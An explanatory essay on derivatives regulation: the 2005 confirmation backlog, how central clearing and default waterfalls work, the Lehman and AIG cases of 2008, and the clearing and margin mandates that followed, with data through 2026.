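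In its second report, in July 2005, the group turned to credit derivatives. It warned that if a company widely named in these contracts defaulted, firms might struggle to settle their trades promptly. It also noted that some customers were transferring unconfirmed trades to other firms. In its third report, in August 2008, a month before Lehman Brothers failed, the group urged the industry to create a clearing house for credit default swaps.

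Of the three reports, the second had the clearest results, because supervisors took up the same problem within two months.

### The backlog of unconfirmed trades

In the early 2000s, a dealer typically faxed a confirmation of a trade's terms to the customer, whose staff checked it against their own records, signed it and faxed it back. Without a signed confirmation, a dealer may learn only when a company defaults that its counterparty recorded different terms.

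Credit derivative trading grew faster than dealers could confirm trades by fax. According to the GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007), large dealers made an average of 644 trades a week in 2004 and 1,450 in 2005. By the end of September 2005, the 14 main dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than they had made in the whole month. Of these, 97,650 were more than 30 days old.

Transferred trades made the problem worse. A hedge fund that wanted to leave a five-year contract early could pay the dealer a termination fee, or avoid the fee by assigning its side to another firm. ISDA's master agreement required the dealer's written consent to an assignment, but funds often did not ask for it. Some dealers learned that they had a new counterparty only when a payment arrived from the wrong firm, which could take 90 days or more because payments were quarterly. Assignments made up 13% of trading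 volume in September 2005 but 40% of the trades left unconfirmed for over 30 days.

The dealers knew about the problem and had tools to fix it. ISDA had published a standard assignment agreement in 2002 and guidance on best practice in 2004. The Depository Trust and Clearing Corporation, which processes securities trades, had launched an electronic confirmation platform, Deriv/SERV, in late 2003. But a dealer that refused unapproved assignments could lose business to one that accepted them, and the platform did little for a dealer whose customers had not joined it. In 2004 firms still confirmed up to 85% of trades by hand.

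No single regulator supervised all 14 dealers or knew the size of the whole backlog, so in September 2005 the New York Fed called the dealers to a meeting with their American, British, German and Swiss supervisors. In October the dealers sent the New York Fed a letter with a plan and joint targets for reducing the number of trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days.

| Date | Target reduction | Trades unconfirmed for over 30 days | Actual reduction |
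|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2005 | – | 97,650 | – |
| 31 January 2006 | 30% | 45,288 | 54% |
| 30 April 2006 | 50% | 27,405 | 72% |
| 30 June 2006 | 70% | 15,997 | 84% |
| 31 October 2006 | – | 5,558 | 94% |

Every month each dealer reported its figures to its main supervisor and to Markit, a data company. Markit combined the figures and sent the totals and averages to the supervisors and the dealers. This let each dealer and its supervisor see whether the dealer was behind the average, without showing the dealer its rivals' numbers.

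Operations staff from two firms would sit in a room together and compare trades until they had confirmed nearly all of them. Dealers also cancelled offsetting trades so they no longer needed confirming. To prevent a new backlog, the dealers agreed to use Deriv/SERV with one another by the end of October 2005 and to require active clients to use it or a similar system by mid-January 2006. The share of trades confirmed electronically rose from 46% in September 2005 to 85% in October 2006.

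ISDA's Novation Protocol ended most unapproved assignments. A firm that signed it promised to obtain the original counterparty's consent by electronic message before assigning a trade. Customers worried that dealers would take too long to answer, so the major dealers promised to reply within two hours. About 2,000 firms had signed by the end of November 2005. The number of assigned trades unconfirmed for over 30 days fell from around 39,500 to around 940 in 13 months, even though assignments generally increased.

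### Why the dealers kept to the deadlines

The supervisors had only 14 firms to persuade, and those firms could watch one another. Most assigned trades ended up with another major dealer, so if a dealer accepted one without consent, a firm it met every week would soon find out. Everybody could also agree on what an unconfirmed trade was and how long it had been waiting, whereas a target for good risk management would have left much more room for argument.

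Because the deadlines were joint, no dealer had to lose customers by acting alone. The dealers also wanted the backlog gone because it took up staff time and could lead to legal disputes. One firm had assigned about 30 full-time staff and 20 consultants to it. The platform and the protocol already existed and did not conflict with the dealers' interests, so the supervisors only had to get everyone to adopt them at about the same time.

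The programme was less formal than most mandates because the dealers set out their commitments in letters, but the letters went to regulators who could examine their books and order changes. In 2005, bank examiners had already directed two banks to plan systems that could handle their trading volume. Dealers and other market participants told the GAO that the regulators' involvement had been crucial to securing cooperation and had helped persuade reluctant customers to sign the protocol.

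The supervisors acted because they saw the risk of a failure, and losses played only a small part in their decision. Only two of the eight dealers the GAO interviewed reported an error from the backlog that had cost them $1 million or more, and they called the losses immaterial.

The same approach worked less well for equity derivatives, whose documents were less standardised. Dealers met their first target, a 25% cut in trades unconfirmed for over 30 days by January 2007, but by the end of March the number had risen to around 43,000 because manual processing could not keep up with trading. Progress in credit derivatives was also hard to maintain. An ISDA survey reported in *Derivatives processing backlogs worsen* found that the average backlog grew from 5.5 days of business in 2006 to 6.6 days in 2007, as trading volume rose by 81%.

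### What the programme left alone

A dealer could confirm every trade within five days and still hold too little collateral against those trades. The monthly figures covered trading volume, assignments and confirmations, and the targets set no limit on what one firm could owe another. Meanwhile, the notional amount of credit derivatives grew from nearly $1 trillion at the end of 2001 to over $34 trillion at the end of 2006.

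The dealers did make it easier to settle contracts after a default. When the car parts maker Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, there were an estimated $28 billion of credit derivatives on its debt but only $5.2 billion of bonds and loans to deliver under them. ISDA developed auctions that set a price for a defaulted company's bonds, so firms could settle in cash. The auctions determined how much a seller of protection owed, but could not ensure that it had the money.

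Collateral posed a similar competitive problem, since a dealer that demanded more of it could lose customers. But confirming trades faster saved dealers trouble, while higher margin would have made their product more expensive and probably reduced their business. The margin needed was also harder to measure than the number of unconfirmed trades, because two competent firms can disagree about how much a swap might lose in ten days. To set a joint target for margin, supervisors would have had to choose a method and impose it on firms that stood to lose revenue.

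The New York Fed's *Over-The-Counter Derivatives* says the 2008 crisis revealed remaining operational weaknesses and large counterparty exposures that firms had not managed properly. Four of the 14 dealers that had met the confirmation targets (Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Wachovia) had failed or been sold by the start of 2009. The insurer AIG, whose swaps also lacked enough collateral, was not one of the 14.

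## What did the failures of 2008 show about central clearing?

The failures of 2008 showed that a clearing house could contain the default of a large dealer, at least for standard contracts. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, a London clearing house closed out the bank's cleared interest rate swaps in under three weeks, at no cost to the other members. Lehman's counterparties spent years arguing over its uncleared trades. The insurer AIG needed a public rescue, but its contracts were so specialised that a clearing house probably could not have handled them. Its near-failure is therefore better evidence for compulsory margin than for compulsory clearing.

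### How a central counterparty works

Suppose dealers A and B agree on a swap and send it to a central counterparty (CCP) they are both members of. The CCP replaces their trade with two new ones on the same terms, one with A and one with B. If B fails, A still has its swap. The CCP's gains on one trade offset its losses on the other, so it is at risk only when a member stops paying.

Clearing also lets members net their debts across the whole group, while close-out netting works only between two parties. Suppose A owes B 60, B owes C 50 and C owes A 40. No pair has anything to offset, so the debts total 150. If the CCP is the counterparty to every trade, A owes it 20, and it owes B and C 10 each.

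Every day the CCP revalues the trades, collects variation margin from members that have lost money and pays it to those that have gained. It also holds initial margin against each member's trades. Murphy notes in *Our Lessons Have Returned* (2020) that CCPs require both for every account they clear.

If B misses a margin call, the CCP can declare it in default and stop it from trading. The CCP still owes A whatever A gains on the swap, but B no longer makes the matching payments. The CCP therefore hedges B's book by making new trades that offset its main risks. It moves B's customers' trades to other members and auctions B's own trades to the remaining members.

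### Who pays for a default

A close-out can lose money because prices may move before the hedges are in place, and bidders may want compensation for taking on a difficult book. The default waterfall sets the order in which the CCP's resources absorb the loss. Here is how a simple waterfall would absorb a loss of 130:

| Resource, in order of use | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulter's margin | 100 | 100 |
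| Defaulter's contribution to the default fund | 10 | 10 |
| CCP's own capital | 5 | 5 |
| Other members' contributions to the default fund | 50 | 15 |

The surviving members lose 15, or 30% of what they paid into the fund. They would have lost nothing if the loss had been 115 or less. If the loss had been above 165, the CCP would have used up all the money it had collected in advance and would have had to demand more from the survivors or impose losses on them in some other way.

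The order also affects how the CCP and its members behave. Because the defaulter pays first, members have less reason to take risks at one another's expense. The CCP's 5 gives it a reason to set margin high enough, though its stake is small compared with the members' 50. Members have a reason to bid well in the auction, because the loss from a bad price may come out of their own fund, but each would rather someone else made the generous bid. *A Risk/Benefit Analysis of Central Clearing of Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives* (Milanesi, 2017) treats this as a problem of cooperation and examines default funds designed to encourage members to participate actively.

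Milanesi also compares the waterfall to a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a security backed by a pool of debts and divided into layers that absorb losses in a fixed order. The safest layer of a CDO rarely loses money, and usually only when the whole economy is in trouble. Similarly, the members' layer of a default fund is most likely to pay out in a market-wide crisis, when the members can least afford it.

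### How SwapClear closed out Lehman's swaps

The London Clearing House launched its SwapClear service in 1999. No law required dealers to use it. They joined because clearing reduced their exposure to one another and the capital they had to hold, according to a *Financial News* report on the Lehman default (de Terán, 2008). By 2008 the clearing house, which had become LCH.Clearnet, was clearing about half of all interest rate swaps between dealers.

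Dealers joined SwapClear voluntarily, but each member had to promise in advance that if another member defaulted, it would lend staff, take part in the auctions and accept some of the defaulter's risk. The members rehearsed this routinely but had never had to do it.

LCH.Clearnet declared Lehman in default at 9:15 a.m. on Monday 15 September. Six traders from member banks, chosen by rota, went to the clearing house's back-up offices and had started hedging by 9:40. They worked under strict confidentiality rules because they could see a failed rival's entire cleared swap book. The book held 66,390 trades in five currencies with a notional amount of $9 trillion, according to LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved* (2008). The traders reviewed the risks daily and added hedges as markets moved. Between 24 September and 3 October, the clearing house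 auctioned the hedged book in five parts, one for each currency.

Lehman had posted about $2 billion of initial margin. The close-out used 35% of it, about $700 million, according to CCP Global's *The Lehman Case*. In the waterfall above, that would be a loss of 35, leaving 65 of the defaulter's margin and everything below it untouched. Margin of only about 0.02% of the notional amount could be enough because most of a dealer's swaps offset one another, leaving a much smaller net risk to hedge.

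CCP Global is the clearing houses' trade body, so both it and LCH.Clearnet had an interest in reporting success. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, a New York Fed study by Fleming and Sarkar, describes the same outcome but also cites the clearing house's account.

The rest of LCH.Clearnet's work that week was less orderly. Lehman also cleared futures there and had mixed some of its customers' positions with its own. LCH.Clearnet needed Lehman's records to separate them, but Lehman's traders were not answering the phone, and the first records it obtained were coded printouts. According to de Terán, the delay lasted about 36 hours. Roger Liddell, the clearing house's chief executive, doubted that it could have waited so long without margin from its other markets. Otherwise, it might have had to close every position at once and leave many customers without their hedges.

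A successful close-out can also be expensive for the defaulter's creditors. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) sold the futures and options that Lehman's American brokerage held on its own account in bulk to three firms, and the brokerage lost more than $1.2 billion. Lehman had used many of these positions to hedge its uncleared swaps. When the swaps ended, the hedges became one-way bets, which made them harder to sell at a good price. The lack of clearing for the swaps therefore increased the loss on the cleared futures and options.

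LCH.Clearnet also had the advantage of running the only clearing house for interest rate swaps. Sourbes points out in *CCPs confront the difficult maths of default management* that several clearing houses now have the same members. If a large dealer failed today, the same banks might have to supply traders and bids to all those clearing houses at once.

### Lehman's uncleared trades

On Sunday 14 September, the day before Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the main dealers held a special trading session to cancel offsetting trades with one another, but very little trading took place. Counterparties later filed more than 6,000 derivatives claims against Lehman, covering over 900,000 trades.

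ISDA's master agreement and the exemption from the bankruptcy stay allowed Lehman's counterparties to end their trades quickly, and most did. By mid-November 2008 they had terminated 733,000 contracts. But Lehman's administrators still had to check each counterparty's list of trades against their own records, value every trade and agree on a final sum. They had settled only 6% of the contracts by July 2009, 46% by September 2010 and 84% by the end of 2012.

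Valuation caused much of the delay. Dealers' buying and selling prices were very far apart in late 2008, and a surviving party often could not get the three quotations that the master agreement required. It then had to make its own estimate. Shortly before the bankruptcy, the Japanese bank Nomura appeared to owe Lehman $484 million. Nomura later claimed that Lehman owed it $217 million. Lehman attributed this swing of about $700 million to a change in valuation method.

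Many counterparties that owed Lehman money, including cities and charities with ordinary interest rate swaps, chose not to terminate their contracts because they would have had to pay at once. They also used the master agreement's default clause to stop making their regular payments. A CCP leaves much less room for this tactic because the losing side has already paid its losses in daily variation margin.

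Dealers often took initial margin from customers without giving any in return, and Lehman sometimes mixed this collateral with its own assets or pledged it to others. As a result, some customers became unsecured creditors for their collateral. Others left before Lehman failed by assigning their trades to another dealer. Lehman then lost the initial margin on those trades, and the new dealer did not replace it because dealers did not post initial margin to one another. These departures drained Lehman's cash in its last days.

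One dispute outlasted the others by many years. The New York Supreme Court's *Lehman Bros. Intl. (Europe) (In Admin.) v AG Fin. Prods., Inc* (2023) concerned 28 credit default swaps that a bond insurer, Assured, had sold to Lehman's European brokerage. Unusually, the contracts required no collateral. Assured terminated them in July 2009 and invited 11 firms to an auction that September, but none bid. Lehman's administrators claimed $485 million from Assured, which said Lehman owed it more than $20 million. After a five-week trial, the court accepted Assured's model of future losses and found that accurate market prices had not existed at the time. The case ended in January 2025, when the New York Court of Appeals refused leave to appeal in *Lehman Bros. Intl. (Europe) (in Administration) v AG Fin. Prods., Inc* (2025).

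Comparing Lehman's cleared and uncleared trades is fairer than comparing Lehman with AIG, because both sets of trades belonged to one firm that failed on one day. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit of clearing, because SwapClear took only standard swaps between dealers, which would have been easier to value even without clearing. The delays by counterparties that owed money are stronger evidence for clearing, since they affected simple swaps too.

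Changes to bankruptcy law could also speed up a close-out. *Restructuring Failed Financial Firms in Bankruptcy* proposes letting American bankruptcy courts sell a failed firm's derivatives one product line at a time. This might have helped find buyers for Lehman's trades sooner, but it would not have put more collateral behind them before Lehman failed.

### AIG's credit default swaps

By the end of 2007, AIG had sold credit default swaps on $527 billion of debt. Most of its losses came from $78 billion of swaps on CDOs, many of which depended on American mortgages. AIG had insured the safest layers of the CDOs, and its executives believed these would pay in full whatever happened to market prices.

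AIG's counterparties had asked for little collateral because its credit rating was high. According to McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, most of the swaps required none until the insured securities had lost a set share of their value. For Goldman Sachs, which held $17.09 billion of these swaps, the threshold was 4% as long as AIG kept a rating in the AA range. For Société Générale, which held $18.64 billion, it started at 8%. Together, the two banks had therefore agreed to leave losses of up to about $2.2 billion without collateral. McDonald and Paulson note that uncollected margin is in effect a loan from the counterparty to AIG.

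The thresholds fell with AIG's rating, so after a downgrade the banks would demand more collateral just as AIG found it harder to raise cash. All three main rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded ($ billions) | Collateral posted ($ billions) | Shortfall ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 15.8 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| 12 September | 23.4 | 18.9 | 4.5 |
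| 15 September | 32.0 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| 16 September | 33.9 | 22.4 | 11.4 |

After the downgrade AIG still had the A rating that Greenspan had described as a safeguard, and it needed a rescue the next day.

The New York Fed lent to AIG on 16 September, and the public support available to AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion. Later that year, a company set up by the New York Fed bought the insured CDOs from AIG's counterparties at market value. The counterparties also kept the collateral they already held, so they effectively received full face value, according to the House Oversight Committee's (2012) account of an audit by the bailout's inspector general. Banks that had accepted weak collateral terms therefore lost almost nothing on these contracts. A rescue had similarly protected LTCM's creditors, but they had paid for it themselves.

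### Could clearing have protected AIG's counterparties?

*Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess* (Michel, 2015), a critique of the post-crisis law for the conservative Heritage Foundation, points out that many of AIG's derivatives were too specialised to clear. A CCP has to value each contract daily to collect variation margin, and it has to find a buyer if a member fails. AIG and its counterparties argued constantly about what the CDOs were worth. Assured's failed auction suggests that a CCP might have found no bidders for AIG's swaps either, which would have left the CCP's surviving members with the loss.

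Netting would not have helped AIG much. A dealer's swaps mostly offset one another, but AIG had sold protection without buying much of it, so nearly all its trades lost money together. A CCP that accepted those trades at the margin rates people thought reasonable in 2005 might have failed along with AIG.

Two parties can exchange margin without clearing, even on a contract that no CCP would accept, as long as they agree on a price or on someone to settle their disagreements. AIG had already promised to do so in some cases. The Royal Bank of Scotland had four of the same kind of swap with AIG, on $1.35 billion of securities, and could demand collateral for any fall in value. If every counterparty had insisted on this, and on initial margin as well, AIG would have had to set cash aside from the beginning and would probably have sold far less protection.

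Strict margin would also have had drawbacks. AIG would have faced calls for cash earlier, based on disputed prices, and its executives could have argued that they were paying for a temporary panic. Later events only partly support that argument. The New York Fed eventually sold the CDOs at a profit, but by October 2014, 59% of the securities for which McDonald and Paulson had data had suffered write-downs.

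### Were derivatives central to the crisis?

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that securities lending was as big a part of AIG's problem as its swaps. AIG's life insurance companies lent out bonds in return for cash, and AIG invested much of the cash in mortgage securities that it could not sell quickly. When the borrowers returned the bonds and asked for their cash back, AIG did not have enough. It paid out $5.2 billion on 15 September alone. McDonald and Paulson put the eventual losses from securities lending at $21 billion or more, compared with more than $30 billion on the CDO swaps. No reform of derivatives would have prevented the securities lending losses, and AIG might have needed a rescue even if it had never sold a swap.

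The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that Bear Stearns, Lehman and several large mortgage firms failed before AIG did. It also argues that the settlement of credit default swaps on Lehman shows that derivatives were not systemically important. In these contracts, which were separate from Lehman's own trades, other firms had insured Lehman's debt. In October 2008 dealers set a price for Lehman's bonds using the auction method they had developed after Delphi's bankruptcy, and the sellers of protection paid what they owed without the chain of failures some had feared.

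This is good evidence that the auctions worked, and it counts against the idea that credit default swaps are dangerous in themselves. But the auction tested whether solvent sellers could settle in an orderly way, not what happens when a seller cannot pay. AIG could not pay, and the government rescued it with public money about three weeks before the auction.

The first of Michel's two broader objections is that swaps were regulated, since federal bank regulators have said that they oversaw most of the market before the crisis. This is a fair correction to the claim that nobody oversaw swaps. But overseeing banks is different from requiring collateral, and some of AIG's contracts did not provide for collateral at all.

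Credit default swaps did not cause the mortgages to default, but they did affect which firms could survive the losses. This answers the other objection, that a swap only moves existing risk to a firm more willing to bear it, so bad mortgages must have caused the crisis. McDonald and Paulson show that selling a credit default swap is economically the same as borrowing money to buy the bond. AIG's published accounts showed about $11 of assets for every $1 of equity at the end of 2007. Counting the swaps as bonds bought with borrowed money, it had more than $16. A bank that bought protection from AIG also exchanged the risk of bad mortgages for the risk that both the mortgages and AIG would fail.

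It is harder to say how much damage AIG's default would have done. On 16 September, its counterparties were short of $11.4 billion of collateral, $10 billion of it at six banks. None of the six would have lost more than 10% of its equity. But McDonald and Paulson estimate that the six banks would have had to sell $312 billion of assets in an already falling market to restore their earlier ratio of assets to equity. Other firms would not have known which banks were exposed, and might have stopped lending to all of them.

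William Dudley, then president of the New York Fed, said in 2017 that the web of uncleared derivatives had significantly worsened the crisis and caused much of Lehman's loss in bankruptcy. His claim about Lehman is disputed. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that Lehman's abrupt filing cost its estate up to $75 billion, of which $48 billion came from derivatives. They also report the opposing view that the estate lost little on derivatives, because counterparties had at first overstated their claims and the court later overturned some of them.

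Murphy finds wide agreement that unrestricted trading between dealers had destabilised some of them. He is less sure that their customers should have to clear their trades centrally. Dealers trade heavily with one another, so one failure can quickly weaken the rest, while a typical customer trades with only a few dealers. The evidence from 2008 fits this distinction well, since the trades that SwapClear handled successfully were between dealers.

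After Lehman failed, SwapClear's share of interest rate swaps between dealers rose from about half in October 2008 to 64% by November 2009, according to LCH.Clearnet (2009). No clearing mandate was yet in force, although G20 governments had agreed in September 2009 to introduce one.

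## Did the mandates that followed 2008 work?

The mandates worked best for standard contracts between large firms. Clearing houses handled about 24% of outstanding interest rate derivatives in 2009 and at least 65% at the end of 2025. Large dealers now post initial margin to one another on uncleared trades. But dealers were already moving towards clearing, so the legal requirement probably mattered most for their customers. The new rules have not prevented every large loss, and margin calls have forced some firms to find large sums of cash during a panic.

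### From the G20 to national law

In September 2009 the G20 leaders agreed that firms should report every over-the-counter derivative to a central database, clear standardised contracts through CCPs, and trade those contracts on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate. Contracts that were not centrally cleared would carry higher capital requirements, and in 2011 the leaders added minimum margin requirements for them. The FSB traces these commitments to problems the crisis exposed, including poor collateral practices and regulators' ignorance of who owed what to whom. The original deadline was the end of 2012, according to WatersTechnology's *FSB Report Highlights OTC Reform Challenges*.

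The United States legislated first, with Title VII of the Dodd-Frank Act, signed in July 2010. Title VII reversed most of the exclusion that Congress had given swaps in 2000. It put the CFTC in charge of most swaps and the SEC in charge of swaps on single securities, such as a credit default swap on one company. Dealers must register and report their trades. The CFTC can require clearing for a type of swap after considering factors such as how actively it trades. Compulsory clearing of the main interest rate and credit index swaps began in March 2013.

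The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) took effect in August 2012 with similar duties, but compulsory clearing began only in June 2016. Under both laws, a mandate applies only to contracts that a CCP already accepts, so neither could have forced a CCP to take on AIG's mortgage swaps.

The margin rules for uncleared trades took even longer. The Basel Committee and IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published their standard in 2013. National authorities then applied the initial margin requirement to the largest firms first. The schedule below comes from the Basel Committee and IOSCO's *Review of the implementation of margin requirements for non-centrally cleared derivatives* (2025).

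| Start date | Smallest corporate group covered, by notional amount of uncleared derivatives |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | €3 trillion |
| September 2017 | €2.25 trillion |
| September 2018 | €1.5 trillion |
| September 2019 | €750 billion |
| September 2021 | €50 billion |
| September 2022 | €8 billion |

Regulators postponed the last two phases of the initial margin rules by a year because of COVID-19, according to the FSB's *OTC derivatives market reforms* (2020). Variation margin, which firms found easier to accept, became compulsory for a much wider group from March 2017.

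### How the rules reinforce one another

The rules for uncleared trades also encourage firms to clear by requiring more margin on trades that aren't cleared. In the five-year swap described earlier, the bank owed about $17,000 of initial margin because the rules assume that closing out an uncleared trade takes ten days. CCPs typically assume five days for the same kind of swap. Potential losses grow roughly with the square root of time, so the five-day margin would be about $12,000.

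The actual difference in margin is less reliable. CCPs usually aim to cover at least 99.5% of possible losses, compared with 99% for uncleared trades, and they charge extra for large or concentrated positions. The FSB's *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* (2018) reports a CFTC comparison using real customer portfolios. Uncleared margin averaged 1.16 times the full amount a CCP would charge, but the ratio ranged from 0.54 to 2.11, so some customers would have paid more margin to clear.

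Banks also need less capital for cleared trades, and 87% of the dealers the FSB surveyed said this had encouraged them to clear. Once enough firms clear a contract, others follow because they can find more trading partners and better prices in the cleared market. All 19 dealers that answered the question about ten-year interest rate swaps said the cleared version was the easiest to trade.

These incentives affect contracts that no mandate covers. Clearing of inflation swaps and of non-deliverable forwards, which are currency contracts settled in cash, rose sharply from around September 2016, when the first margin rules for uncleared trades took effect. The FSB figures do not adjust for growth in those markets, but the timing is consistent with firms avoiding the cost of uncleared trades.

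The margin mandate also produced a new professional standard. Dealers had no agreed measure of margin before 2008, and under the mandate two firms with different models would have argued over margin calls. ISDA therefore developed a shared model, the Standard Initial Margin Model, which it now recalibrates twice a year.

### What has changed

The clearing shares below are all calculated with the same formula. The 2009 and 2018 figures come from the FSB and the 2025 figures from ISDA, both using BIS data.

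| Share of outstanding contracts cleared | 2009 | Early 2018 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate derivatives | 24% | 60% | 65% |
| Credit default swaps | 5% | 38% | 54% |

These are minimum estimates. A CCP turns one trade between two dealers into two contracts, so the raw figures can count it twice. At the end of 2025, CCPs were party to 78.8% of reported interest rate derivatives. If all of those contracts came in pairs, every 100 reported contracts represented 39.4 cleared trades and 21.2 uncleared ones, a clearing rate of 65%. The true rate is probably higher because some cleared trades do not create a pair in the data.

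Whether new trades are cleared depends heavily on how standardised they are. In the second quarter of 2026, firms cleared about 96% of ordinary fixed-for-floating swaps reported in the United States, but only 16% of the more specialised interest rate products, according to ISDA's *SwapsInfo First Half of 2026 and the Second Quarter of 2026 Review* (2026). Uncleared trades in those specialised products totalled $11.4 trillion that quarter.

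Margin on uncleared trades has become substantial too. Leading firms held $524.7 billion of initial margin at the end of 2025, of which regulations required $428.8 billion (ISDA, 2026). The firms also held $1 trillion of variation margin. CCPs required another $423.5 billion of initial margin for cleared interest rate and credit derivatives. Both parties to an uncleared trade must now post initial margin, and the recipient must generally keep it separate from its own assets. Both requirements address weaknesses that Lehman's failure exposed.

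Securities other than government bonds rose from 18.4% of initial margin on uncleared trades in 2017 to 37.2% in 2025, and about half of them were shares and exchange-traded funds. ISDA describes the change as diversification. The rules require firms to discount the value of riskier collateral, but shares are still likely to fall in the sort of crisis that makes a counterparty fail.

The Basel Committee and IOSCO found no material problems with the framework and proposed no changes, but they were reviewing their own rules. Their data do show a large increase in margin relative to the notional amount of uncleared contracts since 2012.

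### How much did the law add?

Clearing between dealers would probably have grown without a mandate. SwapClear already handled about half of interest rate swaps between dealers when Lehman failed, and the main dealers agreed clearing targets with supervisors in 2009. The 24% in the table is lower because it includes trades with customers and other types of interest rate derivatives.

By mid-2015, a year before clearing became compulsory in the EU, dealers in the FSB study's German data were clearing 90% of their new euro interest rate swaps with one another but only 20% of those with customers. The customer share rose above 70% by mid-2017, as the mandate began to apply to more firms.

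This is good evidence that the mandate mattered more for customers, but it doesn't give the exact size of the effect. Dealers had known since 2012 that a European mandate was coming, so some of their early clearing may have been preparation for it. Margin rules for uncleared trades also took effect while customers were moving to CCPs, and probably account for part of the increase.

Clearing mandates have focused on credit indices rather than single-name credit default swaps, which each cover one company or government. Yet firms cleared 63.7% of the single-name and other security-based credit derivatives reported to the SEC in the first half of 2026, according to ISDA. This suggests that capital rules, margin and the advantages of netting can lead firms to clear a good deal without a mandate.

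The FSB also asked firms what they would do if the clearing mandate disappeared but every other reform stayed. Among the 39 dealers that answered, 28% expected to clear less and 28% more. Among the 44 customers, 25% expected to clear less and 16% more. These samples are small, and the firms knew that regulators might use their answers to change the rules. But dealers, customers and CCPs all ranked the mandate as the main reason for the growth in clearing since 2012.

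Those answers are compatible if the mandate solved a coordination problem, because a firm may need a mandate to start clearing but have good reasons to continue once others have joined. One large asset manager said it would probably clear less without a mandate, but that compulsory clearing had brought enough firms into one market to make clearing worth more than it cost. Studies cited by the FSB, including Loon and Zhong (2014) and Du and colleagues (2016), found that the gap between buying and selling prices tends to be narrower for cleared credit default swaps, though the new rules on electronic trading may explain part of the difference.

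### When clearing can increase exposure

Clearing lets a dealer net one type of contract across many counterparties, but it can prevent netting between different types of contract. Suppose B owes A 100 on credit derivatives and A owes B 90 on interest rate swaps, so A's exposure to B is 10. If they move only the swaps to a CCP, that exposure rises to 100. A is better off only if the swaps offset enough of its trades with other members of the CCP.

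Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when the gain exceeds the loss. Their simplest model has N identical dealers and K types of contract. All types are equally risky, and gains and losses on each type are normally distributed and independent of those on the others. Let e be a dealer's average exposure to one counterparty on one type of contract, before collateral.

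Independent risks partly cancel out, so netting K types with one counterparty leaves an average exposure of e√K. Without clearing, a dealer's total exposure to the other N − 1 dealers is therefore

(N − 1)e√K

If the dealers clear one type, they still net the remaining K − 1 types in pairs. The dealer also has an exposure to the CCP of e√(N − 1). Its total becomes

(N − 1)e√(K − 1) + e√(N − 1)

Clearing reduces the total only if

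K < N²/(4(N − 1))

With four types of contract, clearing one type reduces each dealer's average exposure only if at least 15 dealers take part. With ten dealers, average exposure rises from 18e to 18.6e, and with 20 it falls from 38e to 37.3e. Clearing all four types through a single CCP reduces exposure far more. Ten dealers would then each have an exposure of 6e, compared with 12e if they used a separate CCP for each type.

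The pessimistic result depends heavily on the assumption that all types are equally risky. Interest rate derivatives make up 79% of the market by notional amount. If they were three times as risky as each of the other three types, clearing them alone would reduce exposure among ten dealers by about a fifth, from 31.2e to 24.6e. Rama Cont and Thomas Kokholm found in 2014 that realistic differences in risk, along with correlations between types, generally reversed that result.

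Assuming identical dealers has the opposite effect. In Garratt and Zimmerman's *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?*, some dealers have many more trading partners than others. According to FindKnowDo's summary of their findings, *NY Fed Releases Paper Regarding Central Clearing (with Lofchie Comment)*, a CCP is unlikely to improve netting when a market depends on a few central dealers. In some cases clearing raises average exposure but makes it less variable, which a regulator worried about extreme losses might still prefer.

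These results measure exposure before counting margin or the default fund, so they don't show that clearing made derivatives more dangerous after 2008. But poor netting can increase the collateral firms need, and regulators cannot assume that each additional CCP makes the system safer.

### Defaults and margin calls after the reforms

A default at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm tested the waterfall in September 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader who was himself a clearing member, had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. It widened suddenly, and he could not meet his margin call. Closing out his positions cost €114 million more than his own resources covered. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million, and the other members lost €107 million from the default fund.

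The waterfall absorbed the loss as designed and the CCP stayed open. But one person's bet used up about two-thirds of the members' fund for commodities, which suggests the margin was too low for such a concentrated position. The Swedish regulator later fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor over weaknesses in its risk management. The bet was on electricity contracts cleared on an existing commodities market, not interest rate swaps newly subject to a mandate, but an OTC clearing house could also set its margin too low for a concentrated position.

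A failure at a larger CCP would be far more serious. ISDA's *Evolution of OTC Derivatives Markets Since the Financial Crisis* (2021) calls CCPs "new super-systemic entities" and notes that regulators were still finalising rules for rescuing or winding up a failing CCP. Many customers also depend on the same few banks to reach a CCP. The FSB found that five firms handled over 80% of customer margin for cleared interest rate swaps in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Most customers at one large CCP each used only one clearing member. If that member failed, they would have to find another bank when banks were least willing to take on new risks.

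In March 2020 the danger came from margin calls. As markets fell at the start of the pandemic, CCPs raised initial margin by roughly $300 billion across derivatives and other cleared markets, and some firms sold assets to raise cash. No major CCP failed. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, concluded that the reforms "pretty much did the job they were intended to do". But central banks had also supplied enormous amounts of cash, so it is unclear how the system would have coped without their help. International regulators published their final proposals on margin practices in January 2025, according to PostTrade 360's *Global regulators confirm no change to UMR framework*.

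European energy companies had a similar problem in 2022. A power company that sells next year's electricity in advance loses money on the contract when prices rise. It will eventually recover the loss because the electricity it produces will be worth more, but it has to pay margin immediately. Sweden and Finland offered billions of euros in loans and guarantees to keep their power companies from running out of cash. That September, British pension funds faced collateral calls on their interest rate swaps and borrowing, so they sold government bonds into a falling market. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to keep these sales from pushing prices down further.

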